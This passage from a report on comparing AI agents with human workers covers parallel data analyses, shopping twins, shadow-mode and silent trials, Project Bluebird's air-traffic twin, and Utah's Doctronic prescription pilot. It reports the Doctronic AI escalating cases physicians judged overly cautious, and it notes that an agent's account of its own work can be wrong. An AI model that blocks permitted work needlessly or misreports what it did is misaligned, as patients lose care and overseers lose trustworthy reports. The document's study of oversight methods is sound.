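| Market efficiency | −0.2 / −1.1 | 4.2 / 6.7 | −7 to 213 | −171 to 74,491 |
| Trading cost | −0.2 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 7.5 | −187 to 1,390 | −186,075 to 4,124 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 / −3.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | −6 to −2 | −118 to 9 |
| Clients' trading cost | −0.8 / 0.1 | 5.9 / 5.9 | −96 to 70 | −6,275,383 to 870 |
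| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 0.8 | −9 to 981 | −453 to 70 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 21.4 | −42 to 33 | −8,255 to 1,119 |

The human and AI medians are fairly close, but the distributions differed in a statistical test on every hypothesis except the one about overall trading cost. Huang and colleagues describe the AI results as generally less dispersed. Measured by the spread of the middle half of results, they are less dispersed on only three of the six hypotheses. Measured by the middle 80%, they are less dispersed on five, because the biggest difference is in the extremes. People produced far more extreme figures than the AI did, except on clients' use of market orders, where about one AI run in ten reported a yearly rise of 120% or more.

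### Which choices produced the differences

To explain these differences, the researchers listed common analytical choices, identified which ones each team and each AI run had made, and recalculated every estimate from those choices alone. On market efficiency, all 158 AI runs fitted a straight-line trend to the measure over time. Only 36% of the human teams did so, while 58% averaged the relative change from one period to the next. Among the human teams, 34% removed or capped outliers and 24% dropped the opening and closing minutes of trading, but no AI run did either. About a third of the teams used daily figures, as did only two AI runs.

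Combining daily figures with relative changes can produce absurd results. A measure that alternates daily between 1 and 2 has no trend, but its changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, and compounding that over a year gives an astronomical number. In the recalculated estimates, these choices produced some extremely low human results for market efficiency and some extremely high ones for clients' share of volume. The AI runs avoided the problem because none averaged relative changes. Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human teams an "AI error", but they point out that this one removes a bias. Scoring the model on its similarity to the majority of teams would have penalised it for using the better method.

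Comparing choices also does not explain every estimate. For clients' use of market orders, the recalculated AI estimates all fell between −1.1% and −0.1%, so the reported figures as high as 981% must have come from something outside the list of choices. The study does not trace the cause. One possible cause is that the field marking market orders only starts in November 2009, and a program that counted earlier months as zero would calculate an enormous rise. A reviewer would have to read the code or plot the monthly values to check.

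The model also had less information than the teams did. Because the data were confidential, it received only the description and a few sample lines before writing its program, while people could plot the data and spot odd values. Its failure to remove outliers is therefore weak evidence of poor judgment. It was also instructed to process the files month by month, which may have made it less likely to use daily figures.

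Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, removed the first of these handicaps. They gave 150 Claude Code agents full access to ten years of trading data for an American share fund and asked them to test six similar hypotheses. Again, every agent fitted a trend and none averaged relative changes. Gao and Xiao suggest that the instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average yearly change. But the #fincap teams were given much the same wording, and most of them chose a different method.

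A single choice of method could reverse the answer. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Agents from the same model family also tended to choose the same method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used one kind of statistic, and all of those running Claude Opus used another. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) similarly found that independent AI runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether a hypothesis was supported. Several matching answers from one model may therefore reflect only its tendency to use a particular method.

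Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on the reports, which barely changed the spread. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80 to 99% among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, mostly because they imitated what they saw. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. This agreement has the same weakness as a clerk's endorsement of an answer she has already seen.

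### Forty shoppers and their digital twins

The shopping study is a good example of how agreement on an outcome can mean very little. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's chat assistant. Each did two tasks, choosing either a monitor and a wedding outfit or a chair and a hiking jacket. The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each person by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a profile of the person's background, habits and personality, and had the twin do the same tasks.

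All the people bought something, so the twins' F1 score of 0.9 on whether to buy is almost no evidence that the twins decided as people do. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the twins' purchases that matched a human purchase with the share of human purchases that a twin matched. A program that always bought would have scored 1.0 without reading any product descriptions.

People and their twins took very different paths to the purchase. Their action sequences had an average similarity of 0.11 out of 1, based on how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn a person's sequence into the twin's. Twins clicked on more recommended products (1.9 against 1.2 per session) and more of the assistant's suggested questions (0.78 against 0.13). A twin chose the same product as its person in only one session in 80 (1.3%). The twins' choices overlapped more with one another than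 people's did (45% duplicates against 23%).

Sun and colleagues interpret the low similarity as a sign that agents explore more broadly than people. They may be right, but they do not report how similar two people's sequences were, or how closely someone would repeat their own session a week later. If two people also score about 0.11, the figure does not distinguish agents from people. The duplicates are better evidence because Sun and colleagues also report the human figure for them. The twins' profiles were based partly on the people's recorded sessions and feedback, which should have made the twins behave more like those people. Twins built from a survey alone might match even less well.

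### Comparing steps and evidence

In the refund shop, suppose the clerk and the agent both approve the refund for the cracked lamp on day 34. The clerk applied the exception for damage in transit, while the agent misread the delivery date and treated the request as within the 30-day limit. Their decisions agree, but the agent will wrongly refund a customer with the same dates who has only changed her mind.

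The shop can catch this if it saves each decision together with the records the clerk and the agent consulted, the rule they applied, and what they changed in the system. It should take the list of consulted records from the software's own log, because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. The log shows which records the agent opened, but not whether it used them. So somebody has to check a sample of cases to confirm that the dates and amounts behind the decision match the order record, and that the system ended up in the right state, with only one refund issued.

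People and agents click and type differently even when they do the same job equally well, so the comparison should look at more substantial steps. If an agent and a clerk at a shop differ in one of these steps, the shop also needs to know how much its clerks differ from each other there. If half the clerks never read a customer's earlier messages, an agent that skips them is within normal practice, though normal practice may still be poor.

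A more direct approach is to change the step and see whether the result changes. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published research. One agent lists the defensible choices, a second discards the invalid ones, and a third writes a program that runs the rest. The system cost between $28 and $96 per paper. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, so a reviewer should check that definition first.

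The shop could rerun the agent on 100 stored requests with the customer's earlier messages included. If no decision changes, the messages probably matter in fewer than 3% of cases, and the shop can let the agent skip them. This test doesn't suit steps that guard against rare but costly mistakes. Checking whether a refund has already gone out will change hardly any decisions in a sample of 100, but the shop should still require it because it prevents a second payment.

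## Running agents in shadow mode on live cases

Shadow mode tests an agent on live requests instead of rerunning old ones. Live requests reflect what customers are asking for now, including odd problems that nobody thought to put in a test. Because they are new, they also cannot have been in the agent's training data.

### How a shadow run works

In the refund shop, a shadow run could go like this:

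1. When the clerk opens a request, software copies it to the agent.
2. The agent looks up the order and reads the policy with the ordinary tools, since reading changes nothing. Software intercepts the three tools that do change something (messaging the customer, issuing a refund and escalating) and returns a simulated confirmation.
3. Software logs the agent's intended decision, along with the time and the records it opened.
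4. The clerk decides the request without access to that log.
5. Software joins the two decisions by request number, which makes the request a matched case.

Saving each decision as the agent makes it matters because the agent may decide differently if the shop runs it again later. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for teams that automate work on software projects, warns against reconstructing predictions from logs. It also recommends recording the source of each later correction, since some edits are automatic and others come from people whose judgment the team has no reason to trust. For example, if the shop's software closes a request after 14 days without a reply, the database may show a refusal that no clerk made.

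Intercepting the tools shows what the agent meant to do, but not whether it would have done it correctly. GitHub therefore separates previewing an agent's proposed changes from what it calls shadow evaluation, in which the agent makes real changes to a disposable copy of the system. The shop could connect the agent to a copy of its payment system that moves no money. If the agent issued the lamp refund twice because the first confirmation was slow, the copy would show two payments, while a log of its decisions might show only "refund".

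### Matching the time of the decision

The agent should have the same information the clerk had when she decided. A refund in the order record obviously reveals her decision, but other leaks are harder to spot, such as a courier's damage report that arrived an hour after she refused a request. If the agent runs as soon as a request comes in, it may have less information than the clerk, because the customer may add a photograph before she opens the request. The most reliable solution is to keep dated versions of every record, so that the agent's lookups return what was on file just before the clerk acted.

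Historical data can subtly leak information that wasn't available at the time. Project Bluebird, whose agents took the trainee controllers' exam, has built a simulation of the airspace over England that can replay past traffic. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that the simulation moves aircraft using a wind record that meteorologists reconstructed afterwards from observations. Controllers never had that record, so the agents get a forecast instead.

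### When the agent and the person take different paths

A single decision is easy to compare, but many requests take several steps, and each step can change what happens next. Suppose the clerk responds to the lamp request by asking for a photograph, while the agent would have asked for the delivery date. The customer receives only the clerk's message and sends a photograph. The live case then continues from the clerk's choice, so the agent's later steps can no longer be compared with hers.

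Long tasks seldom stay matched to the end. If the clerk and the agent agree on 95% of steps, and agreement on each step is independent of the others, the probability that a 20-step run stays matched throughout is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 99% agreement per step, every step would match in 82% of 20-step runs, and with 90% agreement, in only 12%. At 95%, a run has about 12 matching steps on average before the first difference or the end. The 20th step can be compared in only 38% of runs, and those are probably the easier ones, because hard requests tend to produce a difference early. Measured agreement on late steps will therefore be too high.

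Real runs may stay matched somewhat longer, since disagreements tend to cluster in difficult cases. If the clerk and the agent agree on every step in half of the requests and on 90% of steps in the rest, average agreement is still 95%, but 56% of runs stay matched throughout.

The shop can also ignore differences that don't affect the case. If the agent reads the policy before the order and the clerk does the reverse, the customer's situation is the same. Perhaps only two of the 20 steps, a message and a refund, change anything outside the shop's records. If the agent and clerk agree 95% of the time on each of those, they stay on the same path for about 90% of requests. This helps less in air traffic control because most of a controller's instructions move an aircraft.

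### Restarting, replaying and simulating

The easiest remedy is to restart the agent from the clerk's position after each of the clerk's actions. Software gives the agent the current state of the case and prompts it for only the next action. This produces a comparison at every step, so the shop can see which kinds of step cause the most disagreement.

However, the case history can give the agent hints. If the clerk has just asked for a photograph, the agent can infer that she is considering the exception for damage. The agent also never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If it goes wrong on 5% of steps and is restarted at each step, it makes an average of one mistake per 20-step run. Working alone, the same agent would take an average of nearly eight bad steps per run if its first mistake spoiled everything that followed. Tests that restart the agent can't show how close it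 would come to that worst case.

By replaying recorded cases, the shop can test two versions of the agent on identical requests, or run one version 20 times to see how much its decisions vary. But a recording contains only what followed the clerk's actions, so it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Developers may also have used the same recordings to build the agent. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that Bluebird's developers had ten million past flight records to work with. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) suggest holding back records from some sectors (the blocks of airspace that controllers manage) or some periods for testing.

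A simulator can predict the results of the agent's actions, so the run can continue to the end. Researchers then compare outcomes, such as whether the agent and the human each kept the aircraft apart, instead of individual steps. Only this remedy tests whether an agent can finish a long task on its own, but errors in the simulator can look like errors by the agent. Aircraft are well suited to simulation because they obey physics and their pilots mostly follow instructions. A customer's reply to a message that the shop never sent is much harder to predict.

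### Project Bluebird's live trial

Project Bluebird planned to combine live data with simulation in 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta, an AI agent would receive real-time aircraft positions and courses, along with other information that controllers have. It would instruct simulated aircraft in a *digital twin*, a simulation kept up to date with data from the real system. Controllers at the London Area Control Centre in Swanwick would handle the real aircraft, and the researchers would compare the agent's performance with the controllers' performance.

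The project sends flight data out of the operations room over a one-way link, so the agent's instructions have no route back to a real aircraft. This blocks the agent's actions more firmly than most software could. The link should also keep the controllers' decisions independent of the agent's, because it cannot carry the agent's choices to their screens.

The twin deals with the problem of different paths by dividing the airspace. The researchers choose one or more sectors for the agent. Elsewhere, the aircraft in the twin copy the movements of the real ones. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the twin stops copying its real movements and starts simulating them, with a realistic delay between each instruction and the pilot's response. The agent therefore receives the traffic that the real controllers received, but has to handle the results of its own instructions.

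The agent's starting conditions may still depend partly on human decisions. Controllers in neighbouring sectors can negotiate where and at what height one hands an aircraft to the other. If a busy Swanwick controller asks for an aircraft to arrive lower than usual, the agent will also receive it lower, even if that doesn't suit its plan.

The agent and the controllers would not have quite the same tools either. Keane and colleagues explain that the twin does not support holding patterns or conditional instructions, such as a speed to reach 12 miles before a given point. It also treats an instruction to fly faster than a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. The human controller, in turn, often has a second controller to help with planning. These mismatches could explain some differences in the results, so the researchers would need to check how often each mismatch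 arose during the trial.

There is no public sign so far that the trial has taken place. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described a live shadow trial as an aim. The project had recently gained access to a live data feed, but the team was still developing the twin's ability to use it. NATS's March announcement, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), covers two awards for the project and contains nothing about a live trial.

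Apart from the exam, the closest evidence comes from earlier trials with historic traffic. The project's most advanced agent at the time controlled aircraft between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London, while human controllers handled the sector above and then commented on the agent's performance. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising", and the comments helped the developers make the twin more realistic. But without scores, encouraging comments do not show how close the agent came to a controller's standard.

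### What a fair result would need

Keane and colleagues list possible measures for scoring an agent, including breaches of the minimum distance between aircraft, handovers at the wrong height or place, time spent outside the sector, and fuel burned. They expect an agent to keep aircraft apart at all times. On other measures, they propose testing statistically whether it matches experienced controllers.

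Such a test needs a margin set in advance, because a short trial could easily find no significant difference between the agent and a controller even when the controller is better. Breaches of separation are also too rare for a short trial to measure well. If an agent handled 3,000 simulated flights without a breach, its true breach rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which is far above the rate required of real controllers.

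Errors in the twin could also distort a comparison between simulated and real flights. If the twin's aircraft climb a little too quickly, the agent may appear to save time that no controller could have saved. The researchers could also run the controllers' actual instructions through the twin, which Pepper and colleagues say is possible. The difference between those simulated flights and the real ones would show how much of any gap between the agent and the controllers might come from the twin.

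That check is a little unfair to the controllers, because they gave their instructions to real aircraft. If a simulated aircraft climbed more slowly than the real one had, a controller watching it would have changed the plan, but the recorded instructions stay the same. The check would be most reliable over a few minutes, before the simulated traffic drifted too far from the real traffic.

### How accurate the digital twin is

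The team checks the twin in stages, starting with the incoming data, so that it can trace an error to its source. Keane and colleagues propose comparing the live feed with the historical record of the same period and triggering a warning if the feed falls too far behind. Radar positions arrive about every six seconds, and the team wants the agent and the twin to exchange information within that time. The trial would also run in real time, and one agent struggled to keep that pace in the exam.

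The record of human decisions can also be wrong. For example, the operational system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now". A twin that followed this record would start the descent too early, and a comparison could show a false disagreement. The team corrects the record using radar data, which shows how long the aircraft waited.

Pepper and colleagues tested how well the twin predicts an aircraft's movements by comparing it with BADA, the industry-standard model of aircraft performance, on descents by Boeing 737-800s during one week in July 2019. They chose descents because descent is the hardest phase of flight to predict.

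| Average error | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 |
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

The twin is clearly better than BADA on this test, but if an error of 566 feet per minute persisted, a simulated aircraft's height would be off by 1,000 feet, the minimum vertical separation, in under two minutes. The twin uses typical performance for each type of aircraft and does not yet use a flight's radar track to detect that the aircraft is descending unusually fast.

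The test may also overstate the twin's accuracy. Keane and colleagues report that the predictor was trained on data from July to September 2019, which may have included some of the test flights. The test also used the reconstructed wind record, while a live trial would have to rely on forecasts. Repeating the test on a recent week with forecast winds would give a better estimate of the twin's accuracy in a live trial.

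A useful twin must also reproduce the variety of real flights, because an agent tested only on average aircraft will look safer than it is. Pepper and colleagues compared how long real and simulated 737-800s took to descend, using flights held back from training. The average shift needed to turn one set of times into the other was 32 seconds. The share of aircraft that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most 16 percentage points. The team has not set a pass mark for either figure and judges the match partly by whether the graphs look similar. They plan to add a stricter check of whether 95% of real flights fall within the range that the twin predicts for 95% of them.

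The twin reproduced the training college's simulator well. The researchers took recorded instructions from 31 practice exercises, replayed them in the twin at the same times, and compared aircraft positions every six seconds. In every exercise, average errors were well below the limits college instructors had suggested, which were 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally. This supports using the twin for the exam, but it is weaker evidence about live traffic because the college's simulated aircraft are more predictable than real ones.

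Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses. They also want the twin to warn the agents when live conditions fall outside those it was built for, such as during emergencies or military flights. This is a sensible precaution, but a trial that discards the periods with warnings would not test the agents in those conditions.

### Silent trials in hospitals

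Hospitals call the same arrangement a silent trial. A model makes predictions about current patients, and the clinicians treating them cannot see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues described one in *The silent trial* (2022), using a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction.

The model had an AUC of 0.90 in development. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the silent trial, the AUC fell to 0.50. Kwong and colleagues found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney, and the format of the images had all shifted since development. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

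This is a strong argument for testing on live cases, because the earlier results showed no sign of the failure and the hospital found it before the model could affect anyone's care. But the model made only one prediction per patient, so the problem of different paths did not arise. A silent trial of an agent like MIRA would be harder, because the agent might request a scan that the doctors never ordered. No result would exist, and the agent's next decision would depend on whatever the software returned instead.

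Treatment can also distort the score. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate. The doctors cannot see the prediction, but they notice the same signs and treat the patient successfully. Simply comparing the prediction with the outcome would count a correct warning as a false alarm. To avoid this, researchers can record treatments and have doctors review the apparent false alarms.

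### Effects that a shadow run cannot produce

An agent's decisions in shadow mode are not carried out, so nobody reacts to them. If a live agent approved refunds more readily than the clerk, customers might eventually learn that they could claim for damage without proof. If it refused the lamp refund in a curt message, the customer might appeal, complain or stop buying from the shop. A month of shadow decisions would show none of these reactions, however closely the decisions matched the clerk's.

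Staff don't react to the agent either. If they knew it was checking the same requests, they might become less careful, or they might distrust it and spend longer on each case. Simulation can restore some of these reactions. Bluebird's twin lets people control the sectors next to the agent's, so they have to deal with the aircraft it sends them. But they still know the aircraft carry no passengers, which could make them more tolerant of an awkward handover.

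A shadow run also doesn't show which decision was right when the agent and the human disagree. Researchers can at least measure whether the agent kept the aircraft apart in the twin, but someone would have to settle each disagreement in the shop. At the 89% agreement in the earlier example, 1,000 shadow requests would leave 110 disagreements to settle.

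## Staged pilots in which people check the agent's decisions

In a staged pilot, unlike in shadow mode, the agent's decisions take effect, but at first a person has to approve each one. If the results are good, the organisation moves to checking decisions after they take effect, and later to checking only a sample. Utah began such a pilot in January 2026, when it let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions.

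### How the Utah pilot works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Under this arrangement, Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance.

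The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle.
2. The AI looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
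3. It asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.
4. It either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The contract sets three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
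| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a much lighter second phase, in which the company checks 10% of cases, which would be about 100 patients instead of 1,000. In April 2026, state officials wrote that phase two requires a clinician's review soon after the AI issues a prescription, which is closer to the contract.

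The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. One measure is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves. This is an odd test of readiness because a less careful AI would score higher on it.

### The first results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

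The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. Physicians thought 69% of these escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

The news reports give percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one, so the figures probably come from no more than 250 patients, some of whom renewed several drugs. The table converts the percentages to counts per 100 requests and assumes that the physician would have renewed the prescription whenever an escalation was judged "overly cautious".

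| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The first physician agreed with the AI on about 85% of all requests, with a kappa of about 0.61, which is well above chance. The second column matters most for safety. Physicians were not ready to renew about 26% of requests, and the AI had recommended renewal for a quarter of those. The 91% figure obscures this because most requests are straightforward.

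*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, also says that about three months in, nobody had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each between none and "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but a physician had approved every renewal before a pharmacy received it, so the results reflect the AI and the physicians together. Phase two would be the first test of the AI's decisions without a physician approving them first.

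The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the pilot moves on to lighter review. That is a good reason to want outside reviewers, even if the company's physicians were conscientious. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, criticized Utah for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review, and in October it announced outside evaluators and several new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Neither the review's findings nor any results after the first five months appear to have been published so far.

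### Why these are endorsements

All of these percentages are endorsement rates, because the physician saw the AI's recommendation before approving or questioning it.

Doctronic could get closer to an independent decision by hiding the AI's recommendation and asking the physician to decide from the patient's answers, but the physician would still depend on the questions the AI asked. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, neither would learn that a patient on a blood thinner had hit their head. For a fully independent decision, the physician would have to question the patient too, which takes much longer.

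In a June letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians (2026) warned of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from about 82% to about 46%.

A similar effect could make Doctronic's AI look better than it is. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommended renewals are unsafe, and physicians never question a safe one. If physicians catch 82% of the unsafe renewals, they will approve about 92 of the 100. If seeing the AI's recommendation lowers that catch rate to 46%, they will approve about 95, but the number of unsafe renewals that reach a pharmacy will rise from about two to more than five.

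Nobody has shown that deference is this strong in Utah, where the task is quite different from reading mammograms. The physicians there questioned 9% of the renewals and nearly a third of the escalations, so they were not approving everything. But we can't tell from those figures how many more of the agent's decisions they would have disagreed with if they had judged the cases on their own.

The pilot could directly measure how much the AI's recommendation influences physicians. For a random half of the cases, the physician would record a decision before seeing the recommendation. They would still see it before anything went to the pharmacy, so no patient would lose any protection. If physicians agreed with the AI on 85% of the cases where they saw the recommendation first and on 75% of the others, the 10-point gap would be an estimate of its influence. Phase one is rather small for this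 test. With 125 cases in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 15 points. With 500 in each half, it would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points.

### How the second review raised the total

The increase from 91% to 97% came from giving a second review only to the renewals that the first physician had questioned. If *a* is the share that the first physician approves, and *b* is the share of the questioned renewals that the second approves, then the share with at least one approval is

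a + (1 − a)b

Here *a* is 0.91 and *b* is about two-thirds, which gives a total of 0.97. Since *b* can't be negative, the second review can raise the total but never lower it. Tossing a coin for each questioned renewal would have raised the total to 0.955.

Fierce Healthcare describes the result as normal disagreement between reviewers. If that is right, the second physician would also have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. Suppose the two are equally strict, so that each would approve 91 of every 100 renewals. The second physician approved about 6 of the 9 that the first had questioned, and so would have approved only 85 of the other 91. Both physicians would then approve 85% of the renewals and at least one would approve 97%, so the 91% is a fairer summary than either figure.

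The second opinions were still useful because they suggest that some of the first physician's requests for more information were unnecessary. But Doctronic should also have second physicians check a random sample of approvals, because otherwise the extra scrutiny can only make the AI look better.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given the AI's overly cautious escalations. That may well help patients who need their medicine, but it could also increase the number of approvals that a physician would have questioned. Doctronic should therefore report both these approvals and unnecessary escalations after any such change. The state said that overcaution was appropriate in a new system and that it was in no rush to reduce it.

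### The earlier figure of 99.2%

Before the pilot, Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a higher figure from a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), this study convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

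The study didn't test renewals. Urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, while a renewal depends on how a long-term illness and its treatment have changed. A system could be good at recognising a sinus infection and still fail to notice that a patient's kidneys no longer tolerate a drug.

The definition of alignment also seems to have been generous. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits, so the two differed in about 95, yet the treatment plans failed to align in only four. At least 91 of the 95 visits with different diagnoses must therefore have had plans that counted as aligned. Some of this is reasonable, since many minor infections call for rest and fluids whatever their cause. But a measure that counts plans as aligned so often is not very sensitive to differences in judgment.

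Experts who reviewed the cases where the AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them, which is evidence that the clinician was not always right. The proposal does not state whether the clinicians had already seen the AI's conclusions, so the 99.2% may not measure independent agreement. Even if it does, the 91% from the pilot is a better guide to renewals, because the pilot at least tested that task.

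### Whether the agent needs the full health record

Doctronic's physicians judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered. This makes their decisions comparable to the AI's, but it also makes shared errors more likely. If a hospital told a patient last week to stop taking a drug, the prescription may still look active in Surescripts, so the AI might recommend renewing it and the physician might approve.

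The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the AI should have to obtain the patient's full electronic health record. The Office accepts that the record can contain much that Surescripts doesn't, such as lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. It also accepts that this information matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers.

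Its main counterargument is that people often renew prescriptions with little information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Telehealth doctors usually lack records from other clinics, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on what the pharmacy has on file. Insisting on the full record would hold the AI to a higher standard than these services. It would also make access harder for people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah's adults. The Office considered three options:

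- **Option A:** Doctronic must retrieve the record or, failing that, the patient must have a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these steps, but patients can decline if they give a reason.
- **Option C:** The pilot continues unchanged.

The Office recommended option B. Its point about access is serious, because people who run out of medicine can come to harm. Its argument that the full record would add little safety is weaker. The Office says the list of drugs already excludes those that need routine lab monitoring, but in the same memorandum it asks for current lab results before Doctronic renews the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which are all on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and says kidney tests are relevant for metformin, which is on the list too.

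The Office also relies on a physician reviewing every renewal, but this happens only in phase one, and the physician has the same limited information as the AI. The decision about records matters most in phase three, when physicians will see only a sample.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had objected to the whole pilot in April and asked the state to suspend it immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, possible interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

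The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that the AI already has to make such an assessment and that a physician reviews every renewal. It invited the board to examine how often the AI and physicians agree. In its June letter, the American College of Physicians answered that agreement rates do not by themselves show that the AI is safe to work alone. The College wanted independent evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems, and opposed autonomous renewals until that evidence exists.

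The College is right about agreement rates, particularly when they come from reviewers who saw the recommendation first. The deeper disagreement is about which human standard to use. The Office compares the AI with how clinicians often renew prescriptions, and the board compares it with how they should. An AI could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. If a patient's alternative is a hurried approval by a doctor who has never met them, matching that doctor may be enough to justify a trial, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to look at the patient's lab results.

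Option B could help settle the factual part of the dispute. For patients who agree to share their full record, a physician could first decide from the information the AI had gathered, then decide again with the record open. If the record changed none of 300 decisions, it would probably matter in fewer than 1% of similar cases. If it changed 20, the state would know which drugs and conditions need it. These results would be better than arguments from principle, though they might not apply to patients who refuse to share their records or have none.

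### When to loosen review

Utah has since approved a faster schedule for another company. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of an app that issues initial prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. The app examines photographs of the patient's face and asks about their medical history. It treats only mild to moderate acne and refers more serious cases to a doctor. According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the app issues them. From then until the 500th, they review prescriptions after the app has issued them, and beyond that they check only a sample.

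Nolla's app has to choose a treatment, while Doctronic's AI continues one that a clinician has already chosen. But an unsuitable acne cream will usually do less harm than an unsuitable blood thinner, so a shorter review period is defensible. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also allows outside auditors to check the company's results using individual cases with the patients' identities removed.

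How much a clean run proves depends mainly on its length. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run, roughly 3/*n*. The last column of the table allows for reviewers who notice only half of the serious errors.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest compatible rate | If reviewers notice half |
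|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 (Doctronic, phase one) | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, phases one and two) | 0.24% | 0.48% |

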